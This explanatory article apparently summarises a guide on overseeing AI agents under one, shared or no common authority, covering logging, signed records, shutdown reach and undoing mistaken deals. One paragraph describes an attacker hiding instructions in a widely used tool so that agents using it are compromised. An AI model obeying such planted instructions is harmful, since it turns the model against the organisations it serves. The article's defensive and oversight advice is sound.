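|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Everything the organisation chooses to log | That organisation |
| Several organisations follow shared rules | Each sees its own agents, and a shared platform can see what passes between them | Each can stop its own agents, and the platform can suspend others if the rules allow it |
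| No common authority | Each organisation sees its own agents and the messages they receive | Each can stop only its own agents |

An organisation that governs every agent can introduce any of the monitoring described above, withdraw permissions and ensure that a shutdown reaches all the subagents. But it may be wrong about which tier it is in. If the mail-order firm opens a customer-service agent to the public and a customer sends their own agent to complain, the conversation includes an agent that the firm cannot inspect or stop.

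When several organisations run agents under shared rules, each has only part of the trace. Reid and colleagues recommend shared IDs, so that everyone can tell whose agent acted, and signed logs, so that nobody can change a record later without being noticed. A signature shows which organisation signed a record, but the record may still be false.

The agreement also has to provide ways to undo mistakes. In one of the guide's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then reduces the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can stop its agent but cannot cancel the deal alone, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A waiting period before deals become final would have given the company time to object.

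When agents have no common authority over them, nobody can require them to identify themselves or make them all stop. According to the guide, security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. If an attacker adds hidden instructions to a tool that many organisations use, the operator of the directory listing the tool can remove it, but cannot clean the files of agents that have already used it. Each organisation has to find and repair the damage in its own systems.

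Organisations can join voluntary identity schemes and share incident reports, but these measures cover only participants. The guide's main advice for this tier is therefore that an organisation should treat every outside agent as untrusted and limit what its own agents can do. For example, the mail-order firm could let its customer-service agent look up orders and draft refunds but leave payments to a person. An organisation enters this tier by choosing to connect its agents to unknown ones, so it should set these limits before connecting them.
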